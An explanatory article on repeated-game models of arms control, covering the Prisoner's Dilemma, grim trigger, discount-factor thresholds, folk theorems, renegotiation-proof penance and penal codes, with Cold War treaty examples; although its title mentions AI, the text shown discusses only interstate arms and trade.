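# Returning to an arms race as the punishment for cheating on arms control: repeated-game models and their application to AI

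## What does it mean to punish cheating by going back to an arms race?

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that rival states build, test or deploy. Governments sign them because an arms race is expensive for both sides and may leave neither safer. These agreements are hard to enforce. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) starts from the fact that no authority stands above states, so a government cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises. In many formal models of arms control, the only penalty for cheating is that both sides return to racing once one catches the other. The threat of this return, called *reversion*, gives each side a reason to comply. Economists worked out the logic in the 1970s, scholars of the nuclear arms race took it up in the 1980s, and formal models from 2025 and 2026 apply it to rivals competing to build advanced AI.

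### Two rivals who would both gain from limits

Suppose two states each decide, every year, whether to keep to a limit on missiles (restraint) or to build without limit (racing). Each prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, but does best by racing while the other holds back and worst by holding back alone. Game theorists call these preferences the Prisoner's Dilemma, after a story about two suspects who must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to inform on the other. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, illustrated it with four numbers, which are applied to the missile example below, with State A's payoff first in each cell.

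| | State B keeps the limit | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs are usually labeled T (the "temptation") for racing alone, R (the "reward") for joint restraint, P (the "punishment") for joint racing and S (the "sucker's payoff") for restraint while the rival races. Here T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B keeps to the limit, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraint. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraint. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraint. Joint racing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium because either state could go from 3 to 5 by racing.

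The numbers do not measure anything, and the two states' payoffs need not be equal or even comparable. Axelrod requires only that each player rank T above R, R above P, and P above S, and that R exceed the average of T and S (here, 3 versus 2.5), so that the rivals cannot do as well by taking turns exploiting each other. In a single round, only the ranking matters. Oye pointed out that when rounds repeat, the sizes of the gaps between payoffs matter too. Restraint becomes more likely as the advantage of joint restraint over joint racing grows, and less likely as the gain from racing while the other state holds back grows.

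Some arms races do not have this structure. In the game called Deadlock, a player prefers joint racing to joint restraint, and Oye advised analysts to suspect Deadlock before asking why the parties to a conflict missed a chance to cooperate. The two situations can look alike from outside. According to a note in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, an arms race formally requires only that each side prefer joint escalation to cutting back alone. A missile buildup by two states is therefore weak evidence that both would welcome a limit. If a state prefers the race to mutual restraint, threatening to return to it will not deter that state from cheating.

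### What repetition changes

States set military budgets year after year against the same rivals, which makes their Prisoner's Dilemma a repeated game. The players face the same single-period game, called the *stage game*, again and again, and each can base its current choice on what the other did before. Oye thought that military budgets fit this description fairly well, because next year's options look much like this year's. Surprise attack fits badly, because it changes the options and payoffs in every later round.

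The rounds must also have no known end. Suppose both governments knew that 2040 would be the last year of their rivalry. Neither would have a reason to hold back in 2040, because the other would have no later year in which to punish it. Both could foresee this, so neither would have a reason to hold back in 2039 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the present. Real governments seldom know such a date, which is why Oye gave this objection little weight in international politics.

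The *discount factor*, written δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. A government with a δ of 0.9 values 10 points next year as much as 9 points now. According to Axelrod, δ is less than 1 because players care less about distant payoffs and because there is always some chance that the relationship will end. Oye's example of a player with a low δ is a political leader in a final term.

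Repetition lets a state adopt a conditional plan. Under the harshest, *grim trigger*, a state keeps to the limit until the first violation and then races forever. Axelrod's book calls this "permanent retaliation". Against a rival who follows it, a cheater gets 5 in the year of the violation and 1 in every year after that, whereas a state that kept to the limit would get 3 every year. The model assumes that the rival sees the violation before the next round. Tit for Tat, which won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, is milder. A player using it starts with restraint and then copies the other side's previous move, so if a cheater returns to the limit, the player soon does too.

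A threat deters only if the other side expects it to be carried out. The usual test is *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by deviating after any history, including those the strategies are meant to prevent. Grim trigger passes this test. Once somebody has cheated, both states plan to race from then on, and a state that held back would get 0 that year instead of 1, so it races. A threat to ruin one's own economy to punish a missile violation would probably fail, because the injured state would prefer not to carry it out when the time came.

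### From economics to arms control

The formal argument goes back to Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, "supergame" being an older word for a repeated game. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, summarize what Friedman proved. Take any outcome that all the players prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Sufficiently patient players can sustain that outcome indefinitely if, after any deviation, they all switch to the stage-game equilibrium for the rest of the game. In the missile example the preferred outcome is joint restraint and the stage-game equilibrium is the race, so Friedman's construction is exactly reversion. Friedman claimed only that these strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, but Fudenberg and Maskin note that they meet the stricter standard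 of subgame perfection as well. (Their own paper extends the *folk theorem*, a family of results showing that patient players can sustain many different outcomes.)

Political scientists used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to model the US-Soviet arms race, with its cooperative equilibria representing a possible arms control agreement. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, cites Snyder's 1971 work as an early example, but objects that weapons accumulate from year to year, which a standard repeated game leaves out. Axelrod's 1984 book brought the approach to a wide audience. In its tournaments, computer programs submitted by experts and hobbyists played the game against each other, but Axelrod (1992) recalled in *Citation Classic Commentary* that his original interest was in international politics, especially the risk of nuclear war.

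Axelrod's practical advice was gentler than grim trigger. In a short chapter adapted from the book, he observed that each superpower had sometimes tested the limits of its agreements, and recommended that the other respond early and moderately. Few people have proposed a permanent arms race as a policy. It is best read as the limiting case in these models, useful because it is easy to analyze.

Oye's 1985 essay introduced a collection that applied the same reasoning to security and trade. In that collection, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, compared unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as ways to slow an arms race, using examples from nineteenth- and twentieth-century races that had not ended in war. They also allowed for imperfect intelligence and for governments that misrepresent their aims, which the basic model leaves out. Downs and Rocke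 (1990) later devoted a book, *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, to tacit bargaining, which they considered especially relevant to maintaining treaties.

A state bargains tacitly when it tries to change a rival's policy through its actions rather than its diplomats' words. Axelrod's best-known case comes from the trenches of the First World War, where soldiers often left the enemy's ration wagons alone because the enemy could shell theirs in return. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested something similar for nuclear forces in 1985. Alongside a program of new small missiles, the United States would temporarily disable half its existing forces, sending half its submarines to the Antarctic and piling 20 meters of earth over half its Minuteman silos. It would then invite the Soviet Union to follow within six weeks, and the cuts would become permanent if it did.

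A written treaty adds a good deal to tacit restraint, above all an agreed definition of a violation. Oye noted that Washington and Moscow had markedly different ideas of what would breach their détente agreement, and a rival who cannot tell cheating from compliance cannot reliably punish cheating. Treaties can also create bodies to hear complaints, as the first strategic arms agreements did in 1972. But signing a treaty does not create an enforcer, so in the repeated game a formal treaty rests on the same threat as tacit restraint, a return to the arms race. The difference between the two can be small in practice. The United States never ratified the SALT II treaty, yet in 1985 President Reagan restated a commitment not to undercut it, on condition that the Soviet Union did likewise.

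The model also leaves out how states reach an agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that scholars had wrongly treated the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of bargaining. States must choose among many possible arms treaties before they can enforce one, and the repeated game describes only the enforcement. In Fearon's own model, which includes both stages, governments that care a lot about the future find a deal easier to enforce but also have more reason to hold out for better terms. States could therefore fail to agree for years even when the threat to return to an arms race is credible.

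### Why reversion, and not some other penalty

Part of the answer is that the model leaves the players nothing else. Axelrod's players cannot make binding commitments, change each other's payoffs, eliminate a rival or walk away. All that one state can do to another is to race or not to race. Within those limits reversion is also the harshest penalty there is, because a state that faces a rival who always races can still get 1 by racing too. (The assumption that nobody can eliminate anybody is much easier to accept for trade barriers than for weapons.)

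Reversion is also practical because the injured state carries it out by protecting itself. A government that finds its rival building missiles already has reason to build some of its own, so it does not have to convict the cheater before a tribunal or persuade its allies to pay for a punishment. Domestic politics may also favor reversion. Oye observed that arms suppliers and defense planners tend to resist cancelling weapons even when a rival has made cuts first, which suggests that a return to building will meet less opposition at home than a return to restraint.

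Sanctions and other added penalties usually need more help from other countries than a return to an arms race does. Countries may not help punish a violation that does not endanger them. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, found that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had shown little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and that East Asian states had shown equally little interest in doing the same with Iraq. Still, Roberts reports that the US negotiator Robert Gallucci considered sanctions instrumental in influencing North Korea's leaders during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s.

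The distinction between the two kinds of penalty predates the game theory. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) separated military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement from measures that go further. Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, doubted that restoration would deter much. As Roberts recounts the argument, a violator might expect to gain if the cheating went unnoticed and to lose nothing if it was noticed. To deter cheating, the injured state therefore had to show that it would go beyond restoration, spending more on defense and risking a sharper military competition than the one the agreement had interrupted.

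Iklé's argument is compatible with Friedman's result because the two measure the cheater's payoff against different baselines. Without any agreement, each state in the missile example gets 1 a year. A cheater gets 5 once and 1 a year thereafter, so it ends up 4 points ahead of where it would have been with no agreement, which is even worse than Iklé feared. Compared with an agreement that lasts, the same cheater gains 2 points in the first year and loses 2 in every year that follows. The second comparison is the right one for a state in a working agreement, because cheating would mean giving up continued mutual restraint. Iklé's worry still applies to a government that never valued the limits and signed only to get ahead while its rival held back.

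Reversion can therefore deter cheating only if it meets the *punishment condition*, which is that cheating, followed by the race it sets off, must be worth no more to the cheater than continued restraint. Axelrod stated much the same requirement in words and added that it holds whenever players give the future enough weight. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a patient government will keep to the limit to avoid the race, but a sufficiently impatient one will cheat for the 5 points and accept the race that follows.

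## How bad must the race be for the threat to prevent cheating?

Against a rival who plays grim trigger, a government can keep to the limit every year, or it can cheat and race from then on. Restraint pays R every year. A payoff due in one year counts for δ times its size and a payoff due in two years for δ², so permanent restraint is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

Cheating pays T in the first year and P in every year after it, which is worth

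T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

The threat deters cheating if permanent restraint is worth at least as much as cheating. Multiplying both amounts by (1 − δ) turns this requirement into R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the missile payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A government that values next year's payoffs half as much as this year's is indifferent between complying and cheating, and a more patient one complies.

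Other ways of cheating, such as waiting ten years first or returning to the limit after one violation, don't need separate calculations. A state that waits ten years will then face the same comparison it faces today, and a state that returns to the limit while its rival races forever gets 0 a year instead of the 1 it would get by racing. *Grim Trigger in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online lecture from Game Theory 101, bases this shortcut on the one-shot deviation principle: if no player can gain by departing from its strategy for a single period, no player can gain by departing for longer.

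The cheater gains T − R once and then loses R − P in every later year. Together, the later losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) times one year's loss. This multiplier is 1 when δ is 0.5, 4 when δ is 0.8 and 19 when δ is 0.95. In the missile example, the cheater gains 2 points once and then loses 2 a year, so a multiplier of 1 is enough for the losses to offset the gain.

Suppose the race is less unpleasant, and P is 2.5 instead of 1. The cheater still gains 2 points but then loses only half a point a year. The multiplier must be at least 4, so δ must be at least 0.8. If P is 2.9, δ must be at least about 0.95. When P reaches 3, the race is as good as the agreement, the threshold for δ is 1, and no amount of patience prevents cheating.

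By the same inequality, the highest race payoff that still deters a government from cheating is R − (T − R)(1 − δ)/δ. For a government with a δ of 0.9 this is 2.78, so a race only slightly worse than the agreement is enough. The limit falls to 1.67 at a δ of 0.6 and to 0 at 0.4, and 0 is also what a state gets by holding back alone. A race worse than that might deter even less patient governments, but the injured state would then rather put up with the cheating than join the race, so nobody would believe the threat.

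### How patient are governments?

A threshold of 0.5 is easy to meet if δ reflects only a preference for earlier payoffs. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, reached the same threshold with different payoffs and pointed out that it corresponds to a discount rate of 100 percent per period, so only extremely impatient players would be tempted to cheat. The threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a rate of 25 percent, still far above the interest rates that most governments pay.

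But δ also falls if the rivalry may end. Suppose a government's δ would otherwise be 0.95, and there is a 20 percent chance each year that the game stops. Its effective δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is enough if P is 1 and too little if P is 2.5. (This assumes that whatever follows the end is the same whether or not the state has cheated, which is false if the game stops because somebody has won the race.)

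Cooperation can survive if the chance of the game ending varies from year to year, provided that it never gets too high. As Rasmusen explained, if the chance is constant, players in the hundredth year expect the game to last as much longer as they did in the first, so they always have a future to protect. But if two governments knew that their rivalry would end by a deadline, such as 2040, the time remaining would shrink to nothing. Cooperation would then unravel much as it does when they know the exact date.

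Both states must meet the condition, each with its own payoffs. Suppose State B has the stronger arms industry and would get 2.5 a year from a race, while State A would get 1. If both have a δ of 0.7, A will comply and B will cheat. Whether an agreement holds therefore depends on the state that minds a race least, and an analyst who asks whether a race would be bad "for both sides" or "on average" may miss the problem.

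### What the folk theorems guarantee

Friedman's theorem generalizes this calculation. In any game it covers, a player who deviates gains a limited amount once and loses something in every later period. The multiplier δ/(1 − δ) grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so the losses exceed the gain if players are patient enough.

Fudenberg and Maskin proved a stronger result using the minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player that responds as well as it can. They showed that in a two-player game, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than its minimax. After a deviation, each player holds the other to its minimax for a set number of periods, and then both return to cooperation. With three or more players, the proof needs an extra condition to ensure that the players can reward those who carry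 out a punishment.

This adds nothing to the available penalties in the missile game, because the race payoff of 1 is already the minimax payoff. It matters in games where states can do worse things to each other than race.

The threshold can be sharp. Fudenberg and Maskin gave an example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players can only defect in every period at any δ below 0.5, but permanent cooperation becomes possible at exactly 0.5. With the missile payoffs, some cooperation is possible even when δ is too low for joint restraint. Two states with a δ of only 0.25 could take turns holding back, each getting 5 one year and 0 the next, under the threat of a permanent race if either skipped its turn. They would do worse than under joint restraint, which they are too impatient to sustain.

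These theorems assume that the same game recurs in every period, that all the players survive to play it, and that everyone sees what the others did. Fudenberg and Maskin relaxed the last assumption slightly, so that players need to see one another's actions but not the probabilities with which they chose them. They also cited work by Radner, Myerson and Maskin on games in which players see only outcomes that depend partly on chance, where the result can fail even for two very patient players. All of these assumptions fit a rivalry over weapons poorly, because a cheater may hide its work, or may become strong enough in the first year to change the game or end it.

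A known final date is less of an obstacle than the simple model implies. Fudenberg and Maskin also proved a version of the theorem for long but finite games in which players see a small chance that their opponent is "irrational". Such an opponent might, for instance, be committed to restraint until somebody cheats and to racing afterwards, even against its own interest. That small chance can make restraint worthwhile until near the end of the game.

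The theorems do not predict which equilibrium will occur. Racing every year is an equilibrium at any δ, because neither state gains by being the only one to hold back. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) mentions another equilibrium, in which two states live in disarmed peace in odd periods and fight in even ones. Rasmusen called it "meaningless" to claim that a particular behavior arises in a perfect equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game, since almost any behavior does. So when two governments meet the punishment condition, lasting restraint is possible, but they may still race because each expects the other to.

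### When states choose how much to arm

The missile example gives each state only two options, but governments decide how many weapons to build. Caro-Burnett and colleagues, in the September 2025 revision of their paper, let states choose how much to spend on arms. Two states dispute a resource, such as a territory or an oil field, worth (say) 100 points per period. After seeing each other's arms, they can fight or settle. If they fight, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the total arms, or one half if neither has any, and only a fraction θ of the resource survives. If they settle, they divide the whole resource in the same proportions. All arms wear out by the next period.

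When fighting destroys nothing (θ = 1), each state in a single period spends 25 on arms, expects half of the resource, and is left with 25. If both disarmed, each would have 50. But a state facing an unarmed rival can take the whole 100 with an arsenal that costs almost nothing. In the terms of the missile game, T is 100, R is 50 and P is 25, so disarmament holds if δ is at least (100 − 50)/(100 − 25), or two thirds.

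Destruction makes disarmament easier to sustain. A state that sees its rival arming can refuse to settle, which leaves the cheater with 100θ instead of 100. From the next period on, both states arm and fight, and each gets 25θ. Disarmament therefore requires

50 ≥ (1 − δ)100θ + δ25θ, or θ ≤ 2/(4 − 3δ).

If fighting destroys a fifth of the resource, a δ of 0.5 is enough to sustain disarmament. If it destroys half, disarmament holds even between governments that care nothing about the future. This punishment is harsher than an arms race, because the states also go to war every period. If they refused to settle only in the period when the cheating occurs, and afterwards armed but settled peacefully, the threshold with a fifth destroyed would be about 0.55. Most of the effect therefore comes from that first refusal to settle.

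States too impatient for disarmament can still agree on low limits. The table applies the model with θ = 1. After a violation, both states return to the race, in which each spends 25 and is left with 25.

| Arms limit for each state | Payoff per period from keeping it | One-time gain from cheating | Loss per period once the race resumes | Lowest δ that sustains the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.10 |
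| 10 | 40 | 6.8 | 15 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 45 | 15.3 | 20 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 49 | 32 | 24 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 0.67 |

Going from a limit of 1 to complete disarmament makes the agreement harder to enforce, because it gives each state only one more point per period but raises the gain from cheating from 32 to 50. A small force on each side reduces that gain, because a cheater must then pay for a substantial arsenal and still cannot be sure of winning. States with a δ of 0.5 cannot disarm completely, but they can hold their arms to about 2.8 each, a ninth of what they would spend in the race. A cheater's best response to that limit is to build 13.9, which would win five times out of six. Under the limit, each state gives up less than 3 of the 50 points it would have had under full disarmament.

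The model exaggerates the danger of the last step to disarmament, because under its rule for deciding fights, one rifle always beats none. Under a more realistic rule, the cheater would need a larger force. Still, a dozen hidden missiles matter much less to a rival with a thousand than to a rival with none. The model understates the danger of cheating in another respect, because it assumes that arms wear out every period and so cannot give the cheater a lasting lead. Fearon's complaint that repeated games ignore the accumulation of weapons applies here.

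Caro-Burnett and colleagues thought this version of their model was too hopeful, because it leads either to permanent disarmament or to permanent peace with small forces, which hardly resembles the historical record. They wanted to see whether arming and war would occur even if diplomats always found the best available equilibrium, so they did not use bad diplomacy to explain the difference. Their main amendment lets the winner of a war eliminate the loser, which can reverse the effect of patience.

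A milder change to the model lets the value of the resource vary. Suppose it is worth 200 this year and 100 in an average year. A state that cheats this year gains 100, but the punishment comes in ordinary years and still costs it only 25 a year, so δ must be at least 0.8 instead of two thirds. Less patient states have to arm while the stakes are high to keep the peace, and can disarm afterwards. An agreement designed for average conditions may therefore fail in the year when cheating is worth most.

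In an earlier paper, *Arming as a Strategic Investment in a Cooperative Equilibrium*, Garfinkel (1990) was more pessimistic about disarmament. Nations in that model choose consumption and peaceful investment as well as military spending, and threats and punishments generally will not support disarmament even when nations interact repeatedly. Military spending can rise and fall with the economy, and how it does so depends on whether governments are cooperating or acting opportunistically. In both models, nations can arm to some extent while still cooperating, so a rise in a rival's military budget is not enough to show that cooperation has broken down.

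### Why deeper limits need stronger punishment

In the table, even very impatient governments can keep to a limit of 20, so their compliance with it would reveal little about whether they would keep to a limit of 1. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) made a similar argument about treaties in general. It was a response to scholars it called the managerial school, who had found that states mostly comply with their agreements without much enforcement. These scholars concluded that governments should treat violations as problems to solve through consultation and technical help, not as offenses to punish.

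Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but not the conclusion. They argued that states choose which treaties to sign and mostly sign ones that ask for little, so they have little to gain by cheating.

They called the missing variable the *depth of cooperation*, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries with a δ of 0.95 would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 percent, the threat of two periods of high tariffs is enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even permanent reversion cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. Although these countries are patient by ordinary standards, the threat falls far short of enforcing free trade.

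The exact figures depend on the payoffs in the example, but the pattern has a general cause. In a race, each state is already doing what is best for it given what the other does. A small cut moves it only slightly away from that choice, so it would gain almost nothing by cheating, while it gets the full benefit of its rival's cut. Tighter limits move each state further from its best choice, which increases the gain from cheating. They also make the agreement more valuable, which increases the loss from returning to the race, but this loss grows more slowly than the gain. In the arms contest, going from a limit of 20 to disarmament multiplies the loss per period from returning to the race by 5 and the gain from cheating by about 90.

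Deeper cuts also require a longer race. In the contest, with a δ of 0.9, one period of racing is enough to deter cheating on a limit of 20, but a limit of 1 needs two periods and disarmament needs three. A milder race must also last longer. In the missile example, governments with the same δ would need two years of racing if P is 1 and six years if P is 2.5. Patient governments can therefore often deter cheating without the permanent race of grim trigger, as long as each expects the other to resume restraint when the punishment ends.

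Downs and colleagues stressed that the cheater must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating. Deterrence does not depend on whether the punishment is proportionate to the violation or to the harm the other side suffered. A small violation that brings a large advantage needs a severe response, even if it looks excessive.

They judged that most Cold War arms agreements had been shallow. The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States had none under construction, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. SALT II required real cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Compliance with such terms is weak evidence that fear of a renewed arms race deterred cheating, because the two sides gave up so little.

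The treaties at the end of the Cold War are harder to classify. START cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent without strong enforcement provisions, which looks like a counterexample. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so its earlier building plans are a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without a treaty. The reply is reasonable, but their claim is difficult to test because a treaty's depth depends on what would have happened without it, and a skeptic can usually argue that a successful treaty was shallower than it seemed.

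Downs and colleagues' better evidence comes from trade, where commitments deepened over several decades and enforcement became stricter. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members had used sanctions only once. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation automatic unless the offender stopped or paid compensation. Downs and colleagues believed that the deeper commitments would have been impossible without the tougher rules. Parties to an arms agreement that relies only on the threat of returning to the race cannot raise the penalty like this, because the penalty is the harm the race itself would do them.

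## Would the injured state carry out the threat?

A return to racing passes the usual test of a credible threat, subgame perfection, because a state whose rival is racing does best to race too. (This would change if the race were so dangerous that a state preferred falling behind to resuming it.)

But subgame perfection only rules out departures by one state at a time. The two governments could still abandon the punishment together, and after a violation both have a reason to do so.

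### The case for forgiving a cheater

Each state gets 1 a year in a permanent race and would get 3 if both returned to the limit. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argued that players who can talk after a violation will probably agree to resume cooperation, and were therefore skeptical of any punishment that hurts both sides. They also saw an inconsistency in grim trigger. The players start out believing they can sustain cooperation, and one violation gives them no reason to stop believing this, because it changes neither the payoffs nor the discount factor.

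If A expects B to forgive it, A expects to get 5 in the year it cheats and 3 in every later year. Cheating gains A 2 points with no later penalty, so A does better by cheating however patient it is. A could then cheat again the next year, and B would have no better reason to retaliate than before. B would get 0 a year from an agreement it had joined to get 3, so it would not keep to the limit in the first place.

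Ray's lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006) trace the problem to when the players can talk. The standard theory in effect lets them talk before the game, to pick a good equilibrium, but not during it, so that they will carry out their threats. Rival governments seldom stop talking for long, even during an arms race.

Under Farrell and Maskin's test for threats that survive such talks, a *weakly renegotiation-proof* plan must be subgame perfect and must never lead to a situation that both players like less than another situation the same plan could lead to. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently arrived at the same definition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*. Grim trigger fails this test because each state gets 3 a year if nobody cheats and 1 a year if somebody does.

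### Making the cheater pay

Farrell and Maskin showed that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can survive this objection if the punishment hurts only the cheater. In the missile example, after cheating, A would keep to the limit for a year while B built without limit, and then both would keep to it again. A would get 0 in that year and B would get 5. If A raced instead, it would have to start the year again.

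At a δ of 0.9, A gains 2 points by cheating and loses 3 a year later, which are worth 2.7 when it cheats. The scheme deters cheating at any δ of at least two thirds. Once caught, A can get 1 instead of 0 by refusing to hold back, but this postpones its return to the agreement by a year and costs it 3 points then, so it accepts the penance if δ is at least one third. B would give up 2 points by forgiving A, so it has no wish to renegotiate. (It still ends up worse off than if A had never cheated, because the violation itself cost it 3.)

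Two years of penance lower the threshold for δ to about 0.58. When δ is near 0.5, the states need more complicated schemes, but Farrell and Maskin cite a result by van Damme that renegotiation-proof punishments can sustain mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma at every δ where any credible punishment can. In principle, then, being able to renegotiate doesn't make cooperation harder to sustain for two states in this position.

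Cooperation is harder to sustain in some other games. Farrell and Maskin found that two firms that compete by choosing prices can share monopoly profits only if each gets nearly a third of them. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, no cooperation survives. Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2018), in *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, found an error in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's general conditions and fixed it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The error does not affect the missile example, which needs only the arithmetic above.

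Penance also works when states choose how much to arm. Suppose a state with a δ of 0.9 cheats on complete disarmament in the earlier contest over a resource worth 100 a period. It could atone by staying disarmed for two periods while its rival spent 25 a period on arms and took the whole resource. The rival would insist on the penalty because it would keep 75 a period, compared with 50 under the agreement.

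A government seems unlikely to accept such terms. It would have to admit that it had cheated and stay weak while a rival it distrusts built up its forces. In the model, the penance ends on schedule, but real missiles last for decades, so the cheater would have to trust the injured state to scrap its new weapons. Milder versions seem more feasible, such as letting the injured state exceed the limit by a fixed amount for a fixed time, but these also hurt the cheater less.

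One weakness of the test is that racing every year passes it, because a plan that never changes cannot lead to two situations that both states would rank the same way. The test therefore helps to identify threats that would survive negotiation, but it doesn't imply that states will cooperate. Bernheim and Ray also developed a stricter standard, which only cyclical behavior meets in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for some payoffs and intermediate discount factors.

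Other theorists doubted that renegotiation is so easy. Farrell and Maskin describe Asheim's argument that a cheater should be wary of an offer of forgiveness. The injured state could agree to restore the limits, race while the cheater held back, and then insist on returning to the original plan. Two governments that have just caught each other cheating might well worry about this.

### How long must the race last?

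If the cheater will not do penance, both states can still race for a limited time. Two years of racing are enough to deter cheating when δ is 0.9. But a two-year race deters cheating only if δ is at least 0.62, compared with 0.5 for a permanent race.

Both states would still prefer to skip the two-year race, so it is not renegotiation-proof either. But each would gain only 3.8 points by skipping it, compared with 20 for skipping a permanent race. A government that cares about its reputation with other rivals might give up 3.8 points to show that it carries out its threats, though it is much less likely to give up 20.

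Tit for Tat seems milder still, and a government gains nothing by cheating against a rival who uses it if δ is at least two thirds. But if both governments use it and A races in the first year, B races in the second while A copies B's earlier restraint. They swap roles in the third year and every year after that. From the second year on, B gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 26.3 points at a δ of 0.9. B would get 30 by ignoring the violation, so it would rather ignore it.

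With these payoffs, Tit for Tat is subgame perfect only if δ is exactly two thirds. A would rather cheat if δ is lower, and B would rather forgive if it is higher. The year of penance avoids this problem because B's racing in that year does not count as a new violation.

The table compares these responses at a δ of 0.9. A response deters cheating if the cheater's loss, discounted to the year of the violation, is at least 2. The last column gives the injured state's gain from forgiving the cheater instead of carrying out the response.

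| Response to a violation | Cheater's loss | Injured state's gain from forgiving |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent race | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| One-year race | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Two-year race | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Tit for Tat on both sides | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| One year of penance | 2.7 | −2.0 |

Only under penance does the injured state lose by forgiving.

### Penalties harsher than a race

A permanent race is the harshest penalty in the missile game, but games with more options sometimes allow a harsher one. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) introduced the *optimal penal code*, which punishes each player with the repeated-game equilibrium that is worst for that player. No credible threat can deter a violation that this code fails to deter. The same punishment follows any violation a player commits, large or small, and any refusal to go along with a punishment already under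 way.

Ray (2006), in *Repeated Games*, works through an example of Abreu's in which two firms choose low, medium or high output. Each gets 10 a period if both keep output low, but either could get 15 by switching to medium while the other stays low. If both choose medium, which corresponds to the race, each gets 7. The threat to produce at the medium level in every later period prevents cheating if δ is at least 0.625.

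The firms could instead threaten a short, severe punishment. After a violation, both produce at the high level for one period and get −15 each, then return to low output. If either refuses to take part, they start the punishment again. This works if δ is at least 0.6. In a third punishment, the cheater keeps its output low forever while the injured firm produces at the high level, which gives the cheater 0 and the injured firm 7. This works if δ is at least about 0.53. The injured firm could get 15 by cutting its output to medium, and it keeps punishing only because it would otherwise be the next firm to be punished.

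A state might similarly threaten to build far more than it needs, or to go to war. The two sides would be more likely to renegotiate such punishments than a return to racing. In Abreu's example, each firm gives up 25 points in the disastrous period by not going straight back to low output. The punishments also work only if the cheater plays its part and both sides know the whole plan in advance. Ray warns that they can be hard to compute even in simple models of competing firms. Rival governments seem unlikely to agree on one in a treaty, and a harsh penalty does especially great harm if a false alarm sets it off.

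The rule that one punishment fits every violation can also fail when players move in turn within a period, as Mailath, Nocke and White showed in *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*. Sometimes only a punishment tailored to the particular violation will work. Governments arguably move in turn when they see a rival's budget before setting their own.

### Why patient states may take longer to agree

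The renegotiation objection assumes that two governments will soon restore an agreement if both would gain by doing so. Fearon's 1998 bargaining model gives a reason to doubt this. Two states can sign either of two treaties, and each prefers a different one. Both prefer either treaty to none, but each holds out in the hope that the other will give in first. Once one does, they enforce the treaty with grim trigger.

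Suppose that, for each state, the less favored treaty is worth 5 points a year more than no agreement, and the favored treaty is worth 6 points a year more than no agreement. If governments discount the future at 10 percent a year, Fearon's formula gives an average delay of one year in the equilibrium with the longest wait. At 5 percent the average is two years, and at 1 percent it is ten. Better terms are worth more to a patient government because it cares about the many years it will enjoy them. It also loses less by waiting, because conceding next year is almost as good as conceding now.

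Fearon noted that the same model describes renegotiation after a costly conflict has begun. A race set off by cheating could therefore continue for years while the two sides argued over how to end it, even if neither had planned a long punishment.

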